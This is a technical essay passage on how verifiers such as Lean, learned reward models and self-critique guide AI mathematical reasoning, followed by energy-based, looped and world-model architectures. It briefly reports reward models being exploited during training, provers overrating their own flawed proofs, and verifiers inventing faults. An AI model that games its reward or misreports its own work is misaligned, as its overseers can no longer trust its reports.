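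A checker also lets people or programs split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together with confidence, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026). This greatly reduces compounding errors. Suppose a model has already found the 20 lemmas a proof needs, and it proves each one correctly half the time. If it writes the whole proof in one go, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If Lean checks each lemma separately, the model needs an average of 40 attempts at individual lemmas.

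Lee (2026) notes in *(auto)formalization, but why* that the guarantee covers only the formal statement, relative to the axioms and assumptions used. If a problem asks for the smallest number with some property and the translation asks only for a number with that property, Lean will accept a correct proof for a number that isn't the smallest. So people still have to compare the formal statement with the original problem. This is much less work than checking the proof, which may run to thousands of lines when the statement takes only a few.

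### Repeated sampling and imperfect verifiers

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For p = 5% and N = 100, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. To make use of that one success, the system has to recognize it. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

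p / (p + f(1 − p))

The table uses f = 1%.

| Chance that one attempt is right | At least one right in 100 attempts | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 84% |
| 1% | 63% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 9% |

More attempts don't improve the last column. At p = 0.1%, about 5,100 attempts would bring the chance of at least one right answer back to 99.4 percent, but the verifier would accept about 51 wrong answers along with about five right ones. To restore the 84 percent, it could accept only about one in 5,000 wrong answers. A verifier that works well on exercises may therefore be almost useless on open problems, where right answers are rare.

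Learned verifiers also tend to get worse on such problems. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish rule-based checkers, which compare an answer with a key or run a program's tests, from reward models, which are neural networks trained to score answers. Reward models can score answers to questions that have no answer key, but many become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or reasoning format differs from their training data. Reward models that score every step are often better at choosing among candidate solutions than those that score only the whole solution. It is less clear that they are better at providing rewards during training, because the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes.

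### AlphaProof's search through formal proofs

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Sutton counts as capable of discovery. Lean is its verifier in both training and use. A transformer with 3 billion parameters takes Lean's current list of things to prove as input. It outputs possible next steps and an estimate of how many more steps the proof will need, and a tree search like AlphaZero's uses both. Some steps split a claim into several parts, such as the two halves of a proof by induction, and the search must then prove every part.

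The network first learned to predict text using about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained on about 300,000 steps from Lean proofs written by people. Few formal problems existed for the reinforcement learning that followed, so a language model translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean could check the result even if the statement didn't match the original problem.

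For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains while it is being tested. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalizations, and AlphaProof trains on them before returning to the original. This gives it easier problems to solve, and Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem suggests that a learner needs these when it can't yet solve the target problem. The table shows the share of problems solved as AlphaProof used more computation on each. A TPU is Google's AI chip. The Olympiad set excludes geometry.

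| Computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The trained network with a short search, in the first row, solves about half as many problems as the method in the last row, which uses 360,000 times as much computation.

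AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest problem of the competition. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof took two to three days on each of the three problems it solved, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

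### A model that criticises its own proofs

A year later, Huang and Yang (2025) reached gold-medal level without Lean, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. They used ordinary commercial models without further training. The model writes a proof in ordinary language and tries to improve it. Given a second prompt, the same model then acts as a strict grader and lists every problem, separating critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification. The model uses the list to revise its proof, and the grader checks it again. The program accepts a proof once it passes five times in a row and stops if major problems persist for ten rounds.

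With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems in the 2025 Olympiad. The same models had earned 31.6, 21.4 and 38.1 percent of the points, respectively, when each submitted the best of its 32 attempts. Both methods use many attempts, so much of the difference probably comes from finding and repairing specific errors.

Requiring a proof to pass five separate gradings can make a mediocre grader strict. If the grader wrongly passes a flawed proof 20 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, only 0.03 percent of flawed proofs pass all five. A correct proof with a 90 percent chance of passing each grading passes all five 59 percent of the time. The 0.03 percent figure is too low if the grader misses the same flaw on every reading, which is likely when the same network writes and grades the proof.

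This result is hard to reconcile with the conclusion Huang, Chen and colleagues drew in 2023, when asking models to review their answers usually lowered their scores. The newer models were much stronger, and the prompt asked them to find specific faults instead of giving a general second opinion. Their starting accuracy was also low, which makes the break-even rule easier to meet.

### Training the verifier along with the prover

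DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built the critic into training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues first had experts grade proofs written by a model. Proofs scored 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fatally flawed. They then trained a verifier to write a critique of each proof and predict the expert's score.

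A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score but describing faults that aren't there. The researchers trained another model to check whether the faults in a critique were real and justified the score. Adding this check to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the proof scores less accurate.

The prover learned from the verifier's scores. The researchers noticed that when a prover wrote a proof and assessed it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they also rewarded honest self-assessment:

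R = 0.76 · (score of the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-assessment)

Leaving aside format and the quality of the written critique, the two extreme scores give four cases.

| Proof | Prover's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

A plain right-or-wrong reward would score the last two rows the same. Under this reward, a prover with a flawed proof gets a higher reward if it reports that the proof failed, and a still higher one if it finds and fixes the flaw before finishing.

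As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new labels. The researchers had the verifier read each proof many times and counted a reported fault only if further checks confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human grading.

On candidate problems for the 2024 Olympiad, letting the prover revise its proofs over up to eight attempts raised their average score from 0.15 to 0.27. When it picked the best of 32 such proofs by its own assessment, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.42. So its judgment helped with both revision and selection. In the setting that used the most compute, the system kept a pool of proofs, had the verifier read each one 64 times and refined the best of them for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems of the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition.

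### Open problems in late 2026

Open problems, unlike competition problems, have no known solutions. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed them in *On mass-produced math*. The papers solve 63 percent of the problems completely and special cases of another 27 percent. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples, which can be easy to check once found, but most of the papers contain general proofs.

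Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens. Even at one error per 100,000 tokens, LeCun's formula gives a million-token text a 0.005 percent chance of being free of errors, but errors along the way were acceptable as long as the final proof was right.

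Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the problems. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and published on fewer than a tenth of them. Where there was no complete Lean proof, the model, another model or OpenAI's staff had to judge which attempts had worked. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The three withdrawn proofs were unformalized papers in algebraic geometry that failed because of a sign error.

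One result from this release concerned matrix multiplication. The usual method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method recursively to blocks of larger matrices lowers the exponent to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. By 2024 the best exponent was about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI-generated proofs settled the question. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 3 means a trillion operations, 9/4 means a billion, and 2 would mean 100 million.

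The October paper proved that 9/4 is achievable. Several mathematicians have since given their own proofs, and Shpilka (2026) gives an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*. A 111-page paper of 24 November proved that no method can do better. It assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The compressed networks would then need less computation than a separate theorem allows, so the faster method can't exist. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had expected any proof that the exponent is above 2 to be nearly as hard as the P ≠ NP problem.

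The model found the argument, and Lean checked a formal version stating that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier points out that the Lean version leaves out division, which the paper allows. This makes little difference, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports an outside rebuild of 592 modules of the Lean code, including the theorem about lists of words. Two separately written checking programs accepted it.

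The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture came from a more elaborate system. The conjecture concerns polynomials in many bits whose value stays between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the value when the bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The theorem guarantees that if the polynomial has degree d and its value varies appreciably across inputs, some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶, regardless of the number of bits.

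This matters for quantum computing because the chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" after T looks at its input is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can estimate that chance by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until the unread bits barely affect it. So for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't succeed with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary computer.

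Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran instances of an unreleased Anthropic model inside its own research system. The system produced a complete proof on the third day, which Lean verified, and later improved the result twice. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, trusts the proof because it has a Lean certificate and human experts have read and understood it. He doesn't know how much PSI's system added to the model, so the result shows what the two can do together but not how far the model would have got alone.

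People contributed more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code, and two organizations that develop Lean and its library endorsed the proof the next day. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the written proof would fill more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could check that by reading, so confidence in this proof depends on Lean far more than it does for the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

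### Is the standard of correctness only in the checker?

A critic can accept all these results and reply that the notion of correctness is in Lean, not in the model. On this view, the model produces many guesses and the checker tests them, as in Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo design. AlphaProof fits this description fairly well, since Lean determined every reward in its reinforcement learning and checked every step of its searches.

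But a checker can't make a model more likely to produce right answers. If a model wrote 1,000 symbols at random from an alphabet of 50, the chance of producing one particular proof would be about 1 in 10¹⁶⁹⁹, so no feasible number of attempts would help. Lean allows many useless steps, like the choice of t = r, and the model has to find the few that lead to a proof. Finding them is goal-directed reasoning, even if the standard for success is outside the network.

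The proofs in ordinary language are a more direct answer. Huang and Yang's models found enough of their own errors to improve from about a third of the points to solving five of six problems. They had no formal checker or answer key, and the outside program only counted passes. DeepSeek's prover improved its proofs by its own assessment, and most of the problems in OpenAI's October release had no complete Lean proof when the papers came out. In these cases, at least part of the standard for a correct proof must be in the models' weights, where it affects what they write.

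The critic can still ask where the models got their standard for a right answer. DeepSeek trained its verifier on experts' grades, and developers of reasoning models typically reward answers that pass an automatic check. This supports Sutton's view that something has to define a right answer during training. It doesn't support the stronger claim that a trained model has no such standard, since a model could learn one in training, as a mathematician learns one from teachers.

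The models' internal standard is less reliable than Lean, as the sign error shows, and so is that of human mathematicians. When the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine.

Models are also getting better at translating proofs that meet their own standard into proofs that meet Lean's. In September 2026, a group of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. A model that can translate its own proofs can check them with a nearly perfect verifier whenever it can state the problem formally. Lean cannot check whether a theorem is worth proving, and people still largely choose the problems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing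 centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes people as setting the agenda and supplying the initial strategies.

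## Energy-based, recurrent and world-model architectures

DeepSeek had to train a separate verifier before its prover could judge proofs well, and both models reason in written text. Some researchers would rather build judgment and reasoning into the network itself. Energy-based models learn to score an answer as part of learning to produce one. Recurrent models run the same layers many times, so they can compute for longer before producing any output. World models predict what an action will do, so a system can compare actions before taking one.

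### Improving an answer by descending an energy

An ordinary transformer takes a context and returns probabilities for the next token. An energy-based transformer takes the context x together with a candidate answer y and returns a single number, the energy E(x, y), which is low when the two fit well. To make a prediction, a program starts from a random candidate and repeatedly moves it downhill:

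yᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ − α · ∂E/∂y

where α is the step size. Suppose the energy is (y − 3)², so its slope is 2(y − 3). With a start at 0 and a step size of 0.25, the candidate moves like this:

| Step | Candidate y | Energy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | −6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −3 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.56 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 2.625 | 0.14 | −0.75 |

Each step halves the distance to 3. With a step size of 1, the candidate would jump between 0 and 6 forever. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues found that badly chosen step sizes often made training unstable (*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, 2025).

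In their language models, the candidate is a full set of next-token probabilities instead of one number. Training runs a few steps of descent, scores the final candidate with the usual next-token loss, and adjusts the weights so that the descent ends closer to the right token. This requires gradients of gradients, which increases the compute needed for training.

After training, the model can use extra computation by taking more steps, or by descending from several random starts and keeping the candidate with the lowest energy. The researchers measured the benefit in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. Extra computation improved perplexity by up to 29 percent on text unlike the training data. On a bracket-matching test, more steps alone gave a 7 percent improvement, and more steps with several candidates gave 19 percent.

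A standard transformer couldn't improve in this comparison because it makes only one pass per token. Transformers normally compute for longer by writing a chain of thought, which didn't help models this small. We therefore can't infer from the 29 percent how an energy-based model would compare with a reasoning model.

Gladstone and colleagues also measured how quickly the loss fell as they scaled up models to 800 million parameters. It fell up to 35 percent faster for the energy-based models, but their advantage was slight when the loss was plotted against total computation. Forecasts depend heavily on the size of this advantage. As an invented example, suppose an ordinary transformer's loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is computation, and an energy-based model starts with a loss 5 percent higher. If the energy-based model's exponent is 35 percent larger, it catches up after a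 16-fold increase in computation, but if its exponent is only 5 percent larger, it needs a 300-million-fold increase.

Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEBFM*, trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters with a different design. Their model takes one descent step on a hidden vector, and an ordinary output layer then turns the vector into token probabilities. The table shows average accuracy on 19 question-answering tests for models trained on the same collection of web text.

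| Layers | Ordinary transformer | Energy-based model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36.1% | 36.9% |
| 20 | 39.3% | 42.3% |
| 26 | 39.8% | 44.7% |

The gap grows with size, which is encouraging, but the energy-based models also did more computation per token. On another collection, they matched transformers trained on 7 billion tokens after 3.5 to 5.1 billion. This saves computation only if each token requires less than about 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the model's size. The limit is stricter under the paper's other, smaller estimate of the savings, 0.67 to 2.24 billion tokens. Pu and colleagues plot loss at fixed amounts of computation for their own models but not for the transformers, so the paper lacks the comparison that would show which makes better use of computation.

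Their models are also hard to scale up, because existing software for splitting a model across several chips doesn't readily support gradients of gradients. Each model therefore has to fit in a single chip's memory.

### Running the same layers for longer

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute before it writes a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, got around this by repeating some of the layers. In their model, two layers first turn the text into vectors e. A core of four layers, R, then runs r times, starting from a random state s₀:

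sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1 to r

Two final layers turn the last state into next-token probabilities. With 32 repetitions, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight.

The model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens, with a random number of repetitions that averaged about 32. Two earlier attempts failed. In one, the states of all the tokens became nearly identical. In the other, the core learned to ignore its previous state, so 32 repetitions did no better than one. The successful model improved with repetition, and on harder questions it kept improving over more repetitions.

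| Repetitions | Easier science questions | Harder science questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.2% | 23.0% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 32.5% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 38.2% |

The model solved none of the school math word problems in GSM8K with one repetition and 35 to 42 percent with 32 repetitions, depending on how strictly the scoring treated the answer's format. It also wrote a chain of thought for these problems, so repetition and chain of thought can work together as ways of computing for longer.

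Geiping and colleagues trained a version of their looped model that ran the core only once. After training on 180 billion tokens each, the single-pass version solved about 2 percent of the GSM8K problems and the looped model about 10 percent. The two had the same data and number of parameters, but the looped model sent each token through about 16 times as many layers. A fairer comparison would be with a transformer that uses the same amount of computation on layers with separate weights.

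Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, made that comparison. Every model in their main experiments applied 20 layers to each token, but some got there by repeating a smaller block two, four or eight times. The researchers fitted the loss with a formula in which a looped block of N parameters counts as

r^φ · N

ordinary parameters. If φ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as having that many separate blocks, and if φ were 0, the repetitions would be wasted. They found φ = 0.46, so a block that runs four times is worth about 1.9 separate blocks but costs as much computation as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million and cost as much to train as one with a billion. The looped models' disadvantage was about the same in a test with 20 times as much computation.

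The exponent depends on how the looped model is built and trained. It fell to 0.38 when the researchers trained through only the last few repetitions, a common shortcut that Geiping and colleagues also used. It rose to 0.65 when they gave the model several parallel channels for carrying information between repetitions. In *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), plain looped models also did worse than ordinary ones at equal computation. Looped models with a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward networks, did better than ordinary models, but a mixture of experts without loops did best.

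Meta's *How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large comparison of looped and unlooped models. It covers models with up to a billion parameters and up to 32 loops. More loops helped at first, but eventually the gains stopped or reversed. At comparable computation, a 300-million-parameter model with twice as many separate layers beat the looped versions. Looping did help in one common case, where developers train a small model on far more text than is efficient for its size. There, a model with two loops reached the same loss as an unlooped one with half the text and less computation. Looping is therefore more useful when a model has to stay small, for instance to fit on a phone, than when it can have more layers.

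These comparisons mostly use loss on ordinary text, which may understate the benefit of depth. Predicting most tokens in a web page doesn't require many steps of reasoning, so a model could get better at reasoning without its average loss changing much. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier tests at equal computation in which looped models did worse than ordinary models on factual knowledge but matched or beat them on reasoning benchmarks.

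### Tiny recursive models for puzzles

Two much smaller designs drew attention by beating large language models on puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), from the Singapore company Sapient, describes a network with 27 million parameters that learned Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI puzzles from about 1,000 examples each. An ARC-AGI-1 task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and a new grid. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the new grid.

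The network has a fast module and a slow module, which updates once after every several fast updates. After a series of these updates, the model outputs a complete grid and a score used to decide whether to stop. If it continues, an outer loop runs another series of updates on the unfinished work. Sapient's researchers compared the two speeds to the brain and attributed the model's success to the hierarchy.

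ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested that explanation. The model scored 32 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with the 41 percent its makers had reported on public ones, and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed one part at a time:

- **The hierarchy:** An ordinary transformer of the same size, in the same training program, came within about 5 percentage points. The hierarchical model also used more computation, which may explain part of that gap.
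- **The outer loop:** Allowing one refinement of the answer added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came during training. A model that had trained with up to 16 passes did over 15 points better than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass at test time.
- **The training tasks:** When the model trained only on the example pairs of the 400 tasks it would later face, it still scored 31 percent. The 560 other tasks in the original training set added only 10 points.

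Unlike a language model, the network gets the new grid and an identification number for the task at test time, but not the example pairs. It must have learned the rule for that number during training, so it can't attempt a task it hasn't trained on. The test answers stay hidden, so this isn't cheating, but ARC Prize describes it as using gradient descent to write a separate program for each task into the weights. The transformer's score suggests that the gains come more from the training procedure than from the architecture.

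Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the hierarchy and did better. The Tiny Recursive Model has one network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer y and a scratchpad z. With x as the puzzle and f as the network, it repeats two updates:

z ← f(x, y, z), several times

y ← f(y, z), once

The model scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are language models from the first half of 2025 whose successors are much stronger. Two states seem about right for the design. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on one test fell from 87.4 to 77.6 percent in a version with more scratchpads.

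Part of the score again comes from outside the network, because the program makes many rotated or recoloured copies of each puzzle and takes a majority vote over the answers. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that this accounts for much of the model's performance. These small models are good evidence that repeated refinement can replace a written chain of thought on some puzzles with fixed formats. They can't read a question in words, so they aren't a general alternative to language models.

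### Planning with predicted consequences

LeCun's alternative to autoregressive language models is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates the list for the next image, given an action. The system doesn't predict pixels, because many details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, are unpredictable and irrelevant to the task. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to develop world models at a startup, AMI, and that he still called language models a dead end in July 2026.

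A program can use a world model to choose actions by searching over the model's predictions. Suppose a gripper is at position 0 on a line and a picture of the goal shows it at 3. Each action moves it by −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the program plans two actions ahead. It scores each plan by the distance between the predicted end position and the goal, so lower scores are better.

| Planned actions | Predicted end | Cost |
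|---|---|---|
| 0, −1 | −1 | 4 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 3 | 0 |

The program picks the last plan but carries out only its first action. If the gripper slips and reaches 1 instead of 2, the next camera image shows this, and the program makes a new plan from 1. This is very explicit goal-directed reasoning, because the program chooses actions for their predicted outcome and reconsiders them at every step.

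Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, use the same loop with a much richer description of the scene. If z_g is the encoded goal image and ẑ the prediction after H actions, the program looks for the actions that minimize

cost = ‖ẑ(a₁, …, a_H) − z_g‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. There are too many possible plans to try them all. The program samples some at random, keeps those with the lowest cost, samples new ones near them, and repeats. With the largest model, this takes several seconds on several graphics processors.

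An earlier system, *V-JEPA 2* (2025), learned from over a million hours of internet video and then 62 hours of robot recordings. It could grasp and move objects in places it had never seen, but people had to supply intermediate goals. RoboJEPA gets only one image of the final state. It trained on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot, and its largest version has 8 billion parameters. The table shows success rates on a real robot arm.

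| System | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Image | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Image | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The two π models are vision-language-action models, which output movements directly from camera images and a written instruction. They performed better on the hardest task and worse on the easier ones, possibly because the word "lift" is rare in their robot data. Zholus and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The systems had different kinds of goal and different training, and nobody controlled for how much computation they used. We therefore don't know whether planning with a world model works better than training a transformer to act directly, given the same resources.

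RoboJEPA is also a transformer. It predicts one future state, then uses that prediction to predict the next, so its errors can accumulate much as LeCun says they do in language models. The researchers had to train the model to limit this problem. After training on predictions only two steps long, even large models were unreliable on a simulated task where the arm had to go around an obstacle. When the final stage of training used ten-step predictions, the larger models learned to get around it, but those below 300 million parameters still got stuck behind it.

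The obstacle shows why a planner needs to look far enough ahead. Suppose the arm is 3 units from the goal with an appliance in between, and going around it first moves the arm 4 units away from the goal. A planner that looks one step ahead keeps the arm still, since 3 is less than 4. A planner that looks far enough ahead can choose the detour because it ends at distance 0, but only if its predictions are still accurate at that point. A simulated pushing task was harder still. The arm had to start and finish in the same position, so only the object's movement counted, and no model succeeded until training reached about 10²² arithmetic operations.

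*Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) improves on plain prediction by also training the encoder to keep track of the robot's physical state. On a real two-armed robot, it succeeded at placing an object on bread 84 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for a small JEPA called *LeWorldModel* (2026). That is a large gain, but the comparison is only between two world models.

### What a low energy or cost tells us

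Gladstone and colleagues call the energy a verifier and argue that checking an answer is easier than producing one, just as following a path through a maze is easier than finding it. This is true when the checker knows the rules. But an energy-based language model learns its energy from the next-token loss, so the energy measures how well a continuation fits the training text.

An ordinary language model already provides such a score, −log p(y | x), which is low for likely answers and high for unlikely ones. In the sum 17 + 26, the example probabilities were 0.80 for the digit 4 and 0.12 for the digit 3, so an energy with the same odds would be about 1.9 higher for the wrong digit, 3. If most people who wrote out this sum forgot the carry, the wrong digit would have the lower energy, and more steps of descent would only make the model more certain of it. Kalai and colleagues' theorem about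 errors doesn't assume a transformer, so energy-based models are not exempt from it.

The energy could still be useful as a fallible verifier. A model can use it to compare several candidates without a separate reward model, and it works on any kind of text. Learned verifiers often get worse on unfamiliar material, but Gladstone and colleagues found that extra computation helped more as the text became less like the training data. However, they measured perplexity, and their models were too small to solve many of the problems, so it remains to be shown that low energy picks out right answers. In Pu and colleagues' design, the energy scores a hidden vector that helps produce the answer, not the answer itself.

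Descent can also stop at a wrong answer. The energy (y − 3)² has one minimum, but (y − 3)²(y + 1)² has two, at 3 and −1. With small steps, a candidate that starts at 0 moves to −1. If only 3 is correct, the program has reached a wrong answer, and the energy can't be used to detect the mistake because it is zero at both minima. Gladstone and colleagues acknowledge that their models struggle when there are many separate good answers, probably because training favours an energy function with a single minimum.

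Recurrent models have a similar problem. Geiping and colleagues can save computation by stopping the loop once another repetition barely changes the output, but a stable answer can still be wrong. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's updates sometimes settle on false solutions. The model usually stays at the first state where its updates settle, which tends to be the one nearest its starting point, and the researchers describe this as guessing. They improved the model considerably with techniques that account for this behavior, so the architecture doesn't make the weakness unavoidable.

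The cost function in a JEPA planner has a better claim to be a standard, because a person supplies the goal image and the goal concerns the physical world, as Sutton required. (The planner wouldn't satisfy his demand for continual learning, because its weights stay fixed while it plans.) But the program measures distance in an encoding that the network learned, and a small distance between two encoded images needn't mean that the task is nearly done. In *LeMario*, Bai (2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel to play Super Mario Bros. The model predicted the next five steps well and guided Mario to within two and five pixels of nearby goals. When it was given a single distant goal image, it couldn't reliably get Mario to jump over the first major obstacle. Bai concluded that the model had learned to predict the game without learning how to make progress through it.

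Lean's check of a proof doesn't depend on the prover's training data, whereas all these scores are learned. When such a score is wrong, the mistake may also be harder to find than one in a written argument. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning in hidden states removes the most accessible record of how a model reached its answer. A reader can notice a forgotten carry in a chain of thought, even if the chain doesn't fully reflect the computation, but needs a probe or an experiment to look for one in a hidden state.
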